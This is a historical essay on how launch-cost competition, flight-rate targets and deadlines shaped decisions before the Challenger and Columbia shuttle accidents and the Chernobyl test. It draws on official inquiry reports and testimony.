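In 1977 NASA set the price of a full cargo bay at $38 million in 1982 dollars, assuming it could spread the programme's costs over 500 missions by 1991. By the summer of 1985 it expected to fly only about 165, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success*. NASA was about to raise the price to $71 million, still well below the cost of a mission, which was around $200 million.

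Competition from Ariane constrained NASA's pricing. The Monitor reported that the Soviet Union was offering to launch maritime communications satellites for $10 million each, about half the shuttle or Ariane bid, implying that each bid was roughly $20 million. Ariane was due to launch nine of the 21 communications satellites scheduled for 1985, and the shuttle the other 12. Punctuality also mattered, and only five of the ten shuttle missions planned for 1984 had flown. The Air Force had won the right to keep its own uncrewed rockets, partly because NASA could not guarantee that a shuttle would launch on time.

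In March 1985 Eric Hanushek (1985), deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, explained to a House subcommittee how the cost per flight depended on the number of flights. His estimates for 1989 were as follows.

| Flights a year | Average operating cost per flight | Average full cost per flight, including past investment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $84 million | $150 million |
| 18 | $98 million | $186 million |
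| 12 | $126 million | $258 million |

*All figures in 1982 dollars.*

Each additional flight cost about $42 million, and the programme's other costs, about $2.6 billion a year, did not depend on how often the shuttle flew. If NASA had flown only nine missions in 1989, as it did in 1985, the full cost by the same arithmetic would have been about $330 million each. A customer who paid $71 million for the whole bay reduced the programme's losses by about $29 million, even though the price was less than half the average full cost. This gain was uncertain, because Hanushek thought an extra flight could cost as much as $71 million. But on the central estimate, it made sense for NASA to pursue every customer it could get.

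NASA's proposed price for 1989 to 1991 also depended on the target. At $87 million a flight, it would have covered average operating costs if the shuttle flew 24 times a year, but not if it flew 18 times. NASA could not charge much more without losing business to Ariane, so it had to fly more often to justify the price.

Hanushek also considered having NASA charge only $42 million, the cost of an extra flight. That would keep the shuttle busy, but private American rocket companies could not survive it, taxpayers might end up subsidising foreign and commercial satellite owners, and the government might be tempted to expand the shuttle system when that was not worth the cost. Ariane would probably stay in the market, since European governments seemed likely to go on subsidising it.

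Engineers experienced this competition mainly as a schedule. The Rogers Commission wrote that commitments to customers became a requirement to launch a certain number of flights a year and to launch them on time. When the owner of the Westar satellite asked to move from a flight in December 1985 to one in March 1986, NASA had to change the cargoes of four flights, including Challenger's. NASA generally agreed to such requests and never charged the penalties that its contracts allowed. On another occasion, after an engine shut down on the launch pad, NASA moved a commercial cargo to the next flight to satisfy more customers, which delayed the next three or four flights. Someone preparing a booster or training a crew would have seen a new date or a changed cargo, but not whether a satellite company, a member of Congress or a broken part had caused it.

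Competition from Ariane probably explains only part of NASA's target of 24 flights a year. Hanushek expected the shuttle to fly at least 12 to 15 times a year from 1989 to 1991 whatever it charged commercial and foreign customers, because the government had enough work for it. The remaining nine to twelve or so flights depended on winning outside business. By 1986 NASA had not yet flown even 12 times in a year, and the shortage of spare parts and simulators would have been a problem in any case. Without Ariane, NASA could have charged more or made its customers wait, but the president would still have wanted a cost-effective shuttle, and NASA would still have needed frequent flights to spread its high fixed costs.

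### Two missions due in May

The Galileo and Ulysses spacecraft had to leave for Jupiter in May 1986 or wait about a year. Each was to ride on a Centaur, a rocket stage full of highly volatile fuel, carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. If the crew had to turn back soon after launch, they would have to dump the fuel overboard first, and engineers had not settled how to do that safely.

This date affected the Centaur's safety. NASA had granted the vehicle several safety waivers, and in its hurry to launch the first two, it left off extra protection that it planned for a later military version. After the accident, the agency allotted more than $75 million to improve those two vehicles, according to the Rogers Commission.

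The connection with the January launch is much weaker. Challenger was due to fly again in May, so a long delay would have left less time to prepare it, but waiting a few days for warmer weather would have used very little of the 93 days between 28 January and 1 May. In their testimony about the evening teleconference, the participants discussed seals, temperatures and launch rules, and did not mention Jupiter.

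### Thiokol's contract

In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol over three other companies to develop and build the booster motors, and Thiokol remained its only supplier. NASA considered adding a second manufacturer in 1974 and again in 1978, but shuttle delays and a shortage of money ended both plans. In early 1984 other manufacturers began telling NASA that competition could save it millions of dollars. Four of them responded to a formal enquiry that November, and NASA concluded that all four could do the work. This account comes from *Space Shuttle* (1986) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress.

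According to the GAO, NASA announced on 21 January 1986, a week before the Challenger launch, that it would seek a second source for the motors. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* dated the announcement to late December. On either date, Thiokol's executives would have known of it before the teleconference. Russell Bardos, a NASA shuttle official, told the newspaper that the executives "naturally" were not pleased. He also said the announcement had helped lower Thiokol's asking price in its contract negotiations.

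Those negotiations had begun about two weeks before the launch, and Bardos thought they would have taken another two weeks. They covered 120 to 180 motors, according to the GAO. Thiokol received an estimated $300 million to $400 million a year from its work for NASA. Each flight used two motors, so Thiokol could expect to sell 48 a year if NASA met its target of 24 flights.

A second manufacturer was a real but distant threat to Thiokol. Under NASA's announced rules, Thiokol would keep at least half of the purchase after the one under negotiation. NASA would guarantee a competitor only 40 motors, and the competitor would have to spend between $52 million and $101 million of its own money to qualify. The GAO thought that these terms might discourage anyone from competing. Thomas Russell, a Thiokol spokesman, said that a competitor would need at least five years to start winning business. Asked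 whether the company had felt pressure to act against its judgement, he replied that he could "argue it both ways".

The auditors, by contrast, argued that a company with no competitor may have too little reason to find and correct faults, and that the fear of losing a contract is a useful incentive. NASA inspectors recorded 23 breaches of the quality-control terms at Thiokol in 1984 and 33 in 1985. A later review found no evidence that poor quality control contributed to the accident, so the figures only suggest how the plant was run when it had no competitor. A second manufacturer might have made Thiokol more careful over several years while making its executives more anxious to please NASA in a particular week. Both effects are plausible, but the contract negotiations of January 1986 came too early for much of the first to appear.

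### The evening of 27 January

Each booster motor came in segments, which workers stacked and joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. When the motor ignited, the pressure pushed the metal parts of the joint apart, and the rings had to move into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold made the rubber harder and slower to move. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with cold O-rings to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

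Several flights had returned with eroded O-rings. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, engineers found black soot between the two rings, which showed that hot gas had passed the first one. The O-rings on that flight were at about 53°F (12°C). In July 1985, after finding that gas had eroded a second ring as well, Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's top shuttle managers did not know of the constraint or the waivers.

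NASA cancelled a launch attempt on 27 January because of strong crosswinds and set the next one for 9:38 the following morning. Overnight temperatures were forecast to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit, about –5°C. At around 2:30 in the afternoon, Florida time, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, heard the forecast and called a meeting of engineers in Utah, who were alarmed. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald wanted an engineering decision rather than a management one, and told him to involve the company's head of engineering, Robert Lund, and to have charts and a recommendation ready.

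In a first telephone conference, at 5:45, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until at least noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, should be told. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 and connected Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers presented 14 charts and predicted O-ring temperatures of about 29°F at nine the next morning and 38°F at two in the afternoon. Boisjoly argued that cold rings would seal late, and that the second ring was a dependable backup only for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Lund then recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

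The evidence had gaps. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985, with O-rings at 75°F, had also come back with soot past the first ring. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had far more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. He had been trying to get more data since October.

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching. Mulloy replied that the data did not change the reasoning under which the shuttle had been flying. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. By his own account, he may have added that under such a rule they might be unable to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation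 but would not launch against it.

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but neither changed their minds. Boisjoly later recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that Mason quietly asked the other managers whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that nobody answered. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without the engineers.

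Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. He conceded that the rings would be colder and slower to seal than on any earlier flight. But he said the first ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second would work if the first failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, McDonald had kept arguing for a delay, and told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 to discuss ice on the pad and rough seas in the booster recovery area, but they did not mention the O-rings. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke up 73 seconds later.

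### Why Thiokol changed its advice

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly blamed "intense customer intimidation". Neither statement mentions the second manufacturer, and a link between the contract negotiations and the reversal is an unproven inference. No participant testified that the contract came up in the private discussion. Mason told the commission's staff that NASA's sharp remarks had made little difference to him.

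The timing also makes the contract a poor explanation on its own. Thiokol was already negotiating it and knew that NASA wanted a second manufacturer when Lund and Kilminster advised against launching. Over the next two hours the contract did not change, but Thiokol's managers learned that their customer strongly disagreed with them. The negotiations may have made that disagreement harder to bear, but they also gave Thiokol a reason for caution, because a failed booster would have damaged its business far more than a delay.

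Lund attributed the change to a shift in the burden of proof. He testified that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that its motors were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly remembered the same reversal and added that, under NASA's usual practice, inconclusive data should have been enough to stop the launch. This explanation does not require anyone to have thought about money, although commercial dependence may help explain why Thiokol's managers accepted the new burden so readily.

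Waiting for warmer weather would have cost NASA little. None of the 24 earlier flights had O-rings colder than 53°F, so Thiokol's proposed limit would not have stopped any of them, including those in winter. Mulloy's remark about waiting until April therefore looks exaggerated. The Congressional Budget Office thought a new orbiter would cost $1.7 billion. Counting only that loss, a delay costing $5 million, an invented figure for one day, would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the shuttle by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the delay had cost NASA an entire $200 million mission, the threshold would have been about 12 points. A few photographs of soot could not establish the chance of failure, but they could reasonably have persuaded someone that the cold raised it by more than 0.3 points.

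A permanent temperature limit would have delayed launches every winter while NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year. If the flight-rate target influenced the teleconference, this is the most plausible way, and Mulloy's remark about April is the best evidence for it. But his objection also makes sense as a complaint about procedure, since he wanted to know why a system that had flown 24 times suddenly needed a new rule.

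NASA could have delayed the launch without agreement from anyone outside the programme. Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, and Lovingood had told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. The four Thiokol executives in Utah could have stopped the launch by repeating their original recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said afterwards that he would not have launched below that temperature if he had known about the recommendation.

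### The two inquiries and Vaughan

The Rogers Commission found that NASA officials decided to launch without any outside intervention or pressure, and everyone with a key role in the decision swore to this. By "outside" the commission meant people beyond the officials responsible, such as White House staff. It also investigated a rumour that NASA wanted the crew in orbit for a live conversation during the president's State of the Union address, and found no such plan. The commission did recognise pressure inside the programme, and the same chapter of its report is largely about the strain that the flight rate caused.

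Four months after the commission reported, the House Committee on Science and Technology went further in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). It found that the drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure throughout NASA that "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It also found that pressures to turn a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation" had shifted NASA's priorities towards productivity at the expense of safety. The committee accepted that it, the rest of Congress and the administration had helped to create the pressure by indicating that they wanted reliable schedules and internationally competitive prices.

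The committee focused more on several years of decisions than on the evening of the teleconference. Unlike the commission, it did not think poor communication was the underlying problem. It argued that managers at all levels of NASA and Thiokol had heard about the problem with the joints, but nobody suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA chose to keep flying while it followed a 27-month plan to correct the fault. In the committee's view, engineers had recognised the problem early enough to redesign the joint before January 1986, but managers had put schedules and costs ahead of safety. If that is correct, the important decisions about waiting came in 1985 or earlier, when a redesign would have meant losing many flights and perhaps many customers. Those losses would have been far greater than any from a few days' delay in January, so the flight-rate target and competition from Ariane explain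 the years of flying more convincingly than they explain the teleconference.

Diane Vaughan, who saw the launch as a mistake rather than misconduct, argued that Marshall's managers had followed their normal rules. Waivers were a formal NASA procedure, so using one did not break a rule. Marshall's reviewers routinely questioned contractors hard and expected numbers, and Thiokol's case that evening was weak by those standards. The managers thought they had resolved the matter at their own level, so they saw no duty to report it to their superiors. In her account, years of production pressure had affected what everyone at NASA regarded as ordinary engineering, so nobody had to deliberately put the schedule ahead of safety that night.

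Much of the testimony supports her. Hardy told the Rogers Commission that the discussion was like many others before earlier flights. Mulloy maintained in his testimony that no launch rule had required him to tell Aldrich. Aldrich discovered that the booster office no longer classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to log and explain it after each flight. On 27 January, NASA cancelled the launch without much argument because crosswinds exceeded a written limit, but it had no written limit for the temperature of the joints.

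Other evidence counts against Vaughan's explanation. The House committee agreed that NASA had conducted the formal readiness review properly, but found that managers had waived one of their own launch criteria on 28 January without a valid technical reason, and that Reinartz may have broken a NASA directive by not reporting the teleconference. Lund and Boisjoly, who knew how such discussions usually went, said the teleconference had reversed the normal burden of proof. Vaughan's explanation fits Marshall's managers better than Thiokol's. Mulloy and Hardy had believed all along that the joint was safe enough, and they said so. Lund had concluded that it was unwise to fly, then voted to fly after a discussion that produced no new tests.

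### Leaving the competition

After the accident, the Reagan administration debated whether the shuttle should go on carrying commercial satellites. The historian John Logsdon describes how a presidential directive of December 1986 took the shuttle out of the worldwide competition for launch contracts and reserved it almost entirely for NASA missions. He argues that making the shuttle America's only way into space would by then have looked like a serious policy mistake.

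Competing with Ariane was partly a choice for the US government, which could withdraw the shuttle from a market where it was losing money on average. Boeing, by contrast, could not have stopped competing with Airbus without giving up much of its business. The government could have withdrawn the shuttle before 1986, when the Transportation Department already wanted NASA to charge $150 million a flight so as not to crowd out private rocket companies. Leaving the market did not free NASA from schedule pressure, however. By 2003 its managers were working towards a fixed date with no competitor.

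## Columbia: a fixed date with no competitor

Columbia is the closest available comparison to Challenger. The same agency flew the same kind of vehicle, but NASA had stopped competing for commercial launches after the 1986 accident, so it no longer had customers to lose to Ariane. Its older contest with the Soviet Union ended with the Cold War a few years later. If competitors had been the main reason for NASA's schedule pressure, that pressure should have eased permanently.

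In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. During re-entry sixteen days later, hot air entered the wing where the foam had damaged it and melted the aluminium structure. The board gave as much weight to NASA's history and organisation as to the foam, and covered them in the report's second part, *Why The Accident Occurred*.

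### Where 19 February 2004 came from

When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, the International Space Station was $4 billion over its projected budget. His administration limited the American part of the station to a reduced design called "core complete", for a crew of three. The last piece of that design was Node 2, a module that would connect the European and Japanese laboratories to the station.

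Managers derived the February 2004 date from a limit of four shuttle flights a year. The limit came from a task force on the station's costs, which NASA had set up under Thomas Young in July 2001 at the request of the White House budget office. The board found that, by all accounts, the date was realistic when managers first approved it.

The date mattered because of a test Young proposed that November. NASA would have two years to show that it could build the reduced station competently and within budget. The government would judge the results in autumn 2003 and consider a larger station only if they were satisfactory. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the budget office, told Congress that the administration would adopt the idea, and a week later the president nominated him to run NASA. Staff therefore had good reason to connect the date with him.

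### How the date reached the workforce

The shuttle and station programme managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch, which was still more than a year away. O'Keefe also mentioned the milestone constantly, according to Cowing. Staff found the countdown screensaver amusing because they thought nobody could meet the date, but it reinforced their impression that headquarters was set on the date. One employee told the board that he could not see "why at all costs we were marching to this date".

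Each technical problem used up some of the schedule margin. NASA had to launch the station's parts in a fixed order, so it could no longer fly a later mission while it dealt with a delayed one. A worker said a one-week slip could grow into a couple of months. In August 2002, with Discovery in maintenance for another 17 months, managers decided to modify Columbia for station work immediately after its next flight. That flight was a science mission that would not visit the station, but any delay to it would now threaten Node 2's launch date.

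NASA reduced some testing, scheduled work over the winter holidays and approved a third shift of workers to recover time. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last flight, and five of them were due to work on the next one. The plan for the final five months included four launches, a rate of almost ten a year, which was slightly higher than in 1985, when NASA had four orbiters available and no station to assemble. In December 2002 Young's task force, whose suggestion had led to the date, warned that it carried "significant risk", but NASA kept the date.

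### Flying after the October strike

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off, a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the orbiter to the tank. It hit one of the boosters and left a gouge three inches deep. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed such debris, but foam came off on 65 of the 79 flights for which photographs were available.

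NASA's photo analysts recommended treating the foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required the responsible office to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. NASA had treated every earlier loss of foam that it knew of from the bipod ramp as an anomaly. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, chaired the meeting that decided against doing so this time. He instead gave the tank engineers an "action" to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The reporting date later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

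At a readiness review on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued that foam had never endangered an orbiter in 112 flights. Similar reasoning had reassured managers about Challenger's O-rings. He also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed recently. After some discussion, the managers agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and cleared the flight.

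Delaying that flight past early December would have made the Node 2 date impossible to meet. It would also have kept the station's crew in orbit for more than 180 days, the limit NASA had agreed with its flight surgeons and foreign partners. So at least one reason for hurrying was unrelated to NASA's reputation.

The decision also followed an older pattern. In 1992 NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before closing an anomaly about lost foam. After foam badly damaged Columbia's tiles in 1997, NASA flew nine missions while it tried out corrections. The Node 2 deadline did not yet exist, so it cannot explain why NASA was willing to fly with a foam problem, but it may explain the milder label in October 2002. Because the October strike was only an "action", programme rules did not require managers to discuss it before Columbia's launch, and the documents for the readiness review do not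 mention it.

### The requests for images

The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts saw footage of debris hitting the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. Boeing engineers worked through the holiday weekend with a computer model called Crater. Engineers had tested the model only on debris of up to three cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage, but they wanted to know exactly where the debris had struck.

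On 21 January the NASA and contractor engineers studying the strike agreed to seek pictures. Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team with a contractor's engineer, wrote to an engineering manager, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" A contractor's manager separately asked Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, how to get pictures. The next morning Hale telephoned a Defense Department representative, and the military began looking for suitable equipment.

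Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, what he and Hale had done. Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers who were studying the strike. NASA withdrew the request for images within 90 minutes. According to notes obtained by the board, Ham said that even if they saw something, they could do nothing about it. The board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home.

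Ham also raised a problem with Columbia's own timetable, because turning the orbiter to expose the wing would have interrupted its experiments. The Node 2 date mattered because of the next flight. Atlantis was due to launch about a month after Columbia landed, and Ham was managing that launch too. If the October argument for flying with foam proved unsound, Atlantis would have to wait, and Node 2 might be delayed too.

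On 21 January Ham reread that argument and told Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". Neither had challenged it in October. About an hour after the cancellation on 22 January, she asked Austin and another manager whether they could say that foam was too light to ever endanger an orbiter. Austin replied "NO" that afternoon and explained that NASA had never been able to rule out a catastrophe, but NASA still did not obtain the pictures.

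### How strongly the board blamed the schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was bolder when it introduced its chapter on these decisions than when it reached its conclusions.

| Decision | Introduction to the chapter | Conclusion or formal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Flying on after the October strike | The Node 2 goal "encouraged" managers to continue flying | The countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions |
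| Handling the strike on Columbia | Engineers' concerns lost to the belief that foam was harmless and to "the need to keep on schedule" | The date "may well have subtly influenced" managers |

The board also found that managers worried during Columbia's flight about how the foam strike might affect the launch schedule. Ham's emails support this, but the worry doesn't prove that managers refused pictures because of the schedule.

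The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Refusing pictures would have done little to protect the date, because managers expected questions about the foam as soon as Columbia landed. They had even arranged to rush photographs of the wing to Houston to help make the case for launching Atlantis. They also showed little urgency about the strike. Senior managers saw no need for a review over the holiday weekend, and the mission management team met only five times during the flight, although programme rules called for daily meetings. Managers seem not to have believed the strike was dangerous, and the October review had given them a reason not to. Any influence the deadline had on Columbia therefore probably came mostly through that earlier decision.

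### What a later date would have cost

O'Keefe could have asked the White House for more time, and the programme managers could have asked him. The board wrote that in September 2002 the managers proposed launching Node 2 in mid-March, but the email the board reproduced as evidence still gave the launch date as 19 February.

Only the shuttle could carry the European and Japanese laboratories, so if the launch was delayed, the partners would have had to wait because they had no competitor to turn to. NASA's loss would have been political, and staff did not know how large it would be. One employee wondered whether missing the date would mean "the end of NASA." NASA could have made up the launch within a month or two. Winning back support for a larger station might have taken much longer, though a later administration could have reconsidered.

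The delay from a pause can be roughly compared with the delay from an accident. NASA took 32 months to fly again after Challenger. If a two-month pause had let engineers stop the foam from coming off, which is optimistic because they had been trying for years, it would have saved time on average if it lowered the chance of losing a shuttle by more than 2/32, or about 6 percentage points, over all the flights it protected. Nine flights remained up to and including Node 2, so the threshold was about 0.7 points a flight. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had cited estimates that implied a 1 to 3 percent chance of losing a shuttle on each flight. Foam would have had to account for a large share of that risk for the pause to save time on average. Counting the crew's lives and the $12 billion cost of recovering from Challenger makes the case for waiting much stronger.

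Taking pictures of the wing would have been far less disruptive. It would have taken some time away from experiments, and Node 2 would have slipped only if the pictures, or the repairs that followed, gave NASA a reason to delay it.

The Node 2 date affected late decisions, whereas the training promise on the 737 MAX constrained the design for years. Engineers had designed the shuttle's tank and wing long before anyone chose the date. The managers who decided to keep flying did so in formal meetings, where any of them could have objected.

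### Old habits without the old rival

Columbia shows that a deadline set within government can lead an agency to use up its margins and excuse a known fault, even when no competitor would gain from a delay. It does not show that competition was harmless in 1986. NASA may have begun accepting such faults while it was selling launches and continued to do so afterwards.

The history of the foam partly supports this. The first known loss from the bipod ramp was in June 1983, when NASA was seeking satellite owners as customers. NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without recording any correction to the foam. But it made larger concessions after the shuttle had left the commercial launch market. It began to describe foam damage as a maintenance issue in 1990, and in 1992 it accepted the damage from another ramp loss as a flight risk. NASA had been more careful soon after Challenger. When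 debris struck Atlantis in December 1988, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robotic arm, an arm Columbia did not carry in 2003. NASA seems to have become less cautious as time passed after the accident, which commercial habits alone do not easily explain.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced NASA's culture back further, to the Apollo programme, when the agency raced the Soviet Union to the Moon and grew very confident in its abilities. The investigators had expected to find a safety organisation very different from the one the Rogers Commission criticised, but found clearly overconfident managers and engineers and only the remains of a once robust safety programme. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan argues that past decisions by politicians, engineers and managers combined to produce both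 disasters.

The shuttle programme also shrank between the accidents. From 1993 to 2002 its workforce fell from about 30,000 to 17,500, and its budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the decade. These cuts could have weakened safety without any deadline, though the board found no simple answer to whether the budgets had done so. The board thought that NASA had lost its strongest argument for more money when the space race ended, but had kept its ambitions. To win support for a larger station, the agency had to show that it could meet budgets and dates. Having no rival may therefore have made the 19 February 2004 deadline matter more.

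## Chernobyl: a planned test with no competitor

Columbia's managers were working towards a date that their own agency had set. There is only weak evidence that Chernobyl's engineers faced a similar deadline, although popular accounts often assume they took risks because they had to finish their test on the night of 25 April 1986. Soviet output targets did put the plant under pressure, but they mainly influenced the reactor's design and the staff's willingness to shut it down.

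Much of the evidence comes from INSAG-7, the 1992 report by the IAEA's safety advisers. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which re-examined the accident in 1990 and 1991. *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991), published in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, is the other main account. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, supervised the test and later served four years in prison. He had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor, but the commission agreed with him on several points.

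### A test that kept failing

The test concerned an unlikely accident in which a large coolant pipe burst just as the station lost its outside electricity. The diesel generators would take about a minute to start powering the emergency cooling pumps, and the reactor's designers wanted the slowing turbine to power them until then. A blackout alone was less serious because the main pumps carried weights that kept them turning for several minutes, according to *Prelude*, a detailed blog post on the plant's preparations.

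Engineers first tried the idea on Chernobyl's Unit 3 in 1982. The slowing generator could not supply suitable current for long enough, so they modified its regulator and tested again in 1984 and 1985. In November 1985, according to *Prelude*, a run on Unit 4 seemed to work, but the oscilloscope recorded nothing. The plant arranged to repeat it during the maintenance shutdown planned the following April. Chernobyl persisted because audits had drawn attention to the missing result. Other plants with the same type of reactor, the RBMK, deleted the feature from their regulations.

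A related story is that the managers should have done the test before Unit 4 opened and falsely signed it off to meet a deadline. This is partly supported. The commission confirmed that Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without the test, which it thought should have been done before start-up. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, a Soviet court found in 1987 that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, had signed a document on 31 December 1983 declaring that all tests had succeeded. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, dates the reactor's first connection to the grid to 22 December, so the managers may well have wanted to report it finished before the year ended.

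But *Prelude* argues that the designers had never worked out the feature in detail, and that implementing it required extensive changes to the turbine and the electrical system. If so, the managers had nothing ready to test in 1983. The signature, if the court described it fairly, is evidence of a year-end deadline for opening the reactor. It is little evidence of deadline pressure in April 1986, when Unit 4 had already run for 28 months without the feature.

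### What postponing would have cost

If the managers had dropped the test, maintenance would have gone ahead, because the reactor was shutting down anyway. They would probably have run the test at the next suitable shutdown, perhaps some months later, and until then the plant would have kept failing that item in its audits. Dontekhenergo, the state enterprise that wrote the test programme, would have had to send its people back.

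The shutdown was crowded with other work. Three employees of the Kharkov turbine factory had parked a mobile laboratory beside the turbine to measure its vibrations, and specialists from the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific adviser, had flown in to try cooling the reactor with air the next morning. People find it awkward to cancel plans when visitors are waiting, but postponing the turbine test would have caused only a small, recoverable loss.

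Nobody has produced good evidence that the managers expected a reward for completing the test. The 2019 television drama *Chernobyl* includes a conversation in which they look forward to promotions. Based on True Story's *Chernobyl Part 5*, a podcast that compares dramas with the historical record, reports that there was talk of moving Bryukhanov to Moscow and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, was in line to replace him. Its presenter found no sign that the conversation took place. A podcast is a weak source, and talk of promotion would not show that anyone's promotion depended on this test.

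### Why low power was dangerous

The RBMK had several faults that became serious together when it ran at low power with most of its control rods withdrawn.

When a reactor reduces its power, xenon gas builds up in the fuel for some hours. Xenon absorbs neutrons, which slows the chain reaction, so operators pull control rods out to compensate. Chernobyl's staff tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, roughly how many control rods' worth of neutron absorption remained in the core. They needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down. They understood this limit as a way to keep the power evenly spread through a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown also depended on the margin.

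Steam made the reactor unstable. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so as more water boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil still more. Near full power, other effects limited this feedback. At low power, a small increase in heat produced much more steam, and withdrawing the control rods made the feedback stronger.

The fault in the control rods came from a length of graphite that hung below the absorbing part of each one. When a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water stood beneath the graphite, and as the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water aside. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could slow it. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely. Calculations made after the accident suggest that the emergency button would have cut the reaction sharply with a margin of about 30 rods, but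 with a margin of 7 it would have accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

### 25 and 26 April by the clock

The following table shows the reactor's heat output and control-rod margin. At full power, the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, about a third of which became electricity.

| Time | Heat output (megawatts) | Margin (rods) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 | 31 | Power reduction begins |
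| 07:10 | about 1,500 | 13.2 | Computer omits some rods |
| 15:20 | about 1,500 | 16.8 | Test already postponed |
| 23:10 | about 1,500 | 26 | Power reduction resumes |
| 26 April, 00:00 | 760 | 24 | Night shift takes over |
| 00:28 | 500, falling to 30 | unknown | Loss of power |
| 01:03 | 200 | unknown | Power stabilised |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | 8 | Margin calculated after the accident |

*Times and most figures come from the Soviet commission. The midnight figures are Dyatlov's.*

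The reading of 13.2 rods on the morning of 25 April required an immediate shutdown. The computer had left out the twelve automatic rods, however, and Malík's amateur chronology, which compares the witnesses' accounts, puts the true margin at around 18. The commission nevertheless assumed that the staff had knowingly broken the rule. Igor Kazachkov, who took over the day shift at 8 a.m., later told the writer Yuri Shcherbak that the unit had often run with too few rods and nothing had happened. He thought his superiors would have found a pretext to dismiss him if he had shut it down for that reason, since the plant was always "chasing the plan". His is the clearest testimony of production pressure from anyone in the control room, but he was talking about the supply of electricity and did not mention the test.

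The crew expected to begin the test soon after 2 p.m. They had spent hours turning large valves by hand to disconnect the emergency core cooling system, as the programme required. Then the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the plant to keep the reactor running. Dyatlov attributed the request to the delayed start-up of another power station, while Kazachkov remembered that a unit elsewhere had gone offline. Kazachkov regarded such requests as normal.

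The reactor stayed at about half power until 23:10. With one turbine running at up to 500 megawatts of electricity, it could have supplied about 4,600 megawatt-hours in those nine hours, less than five hours' output at full power. The managers could therefore postpone the test, and they did so without argument to supply a modest amount of electricity.

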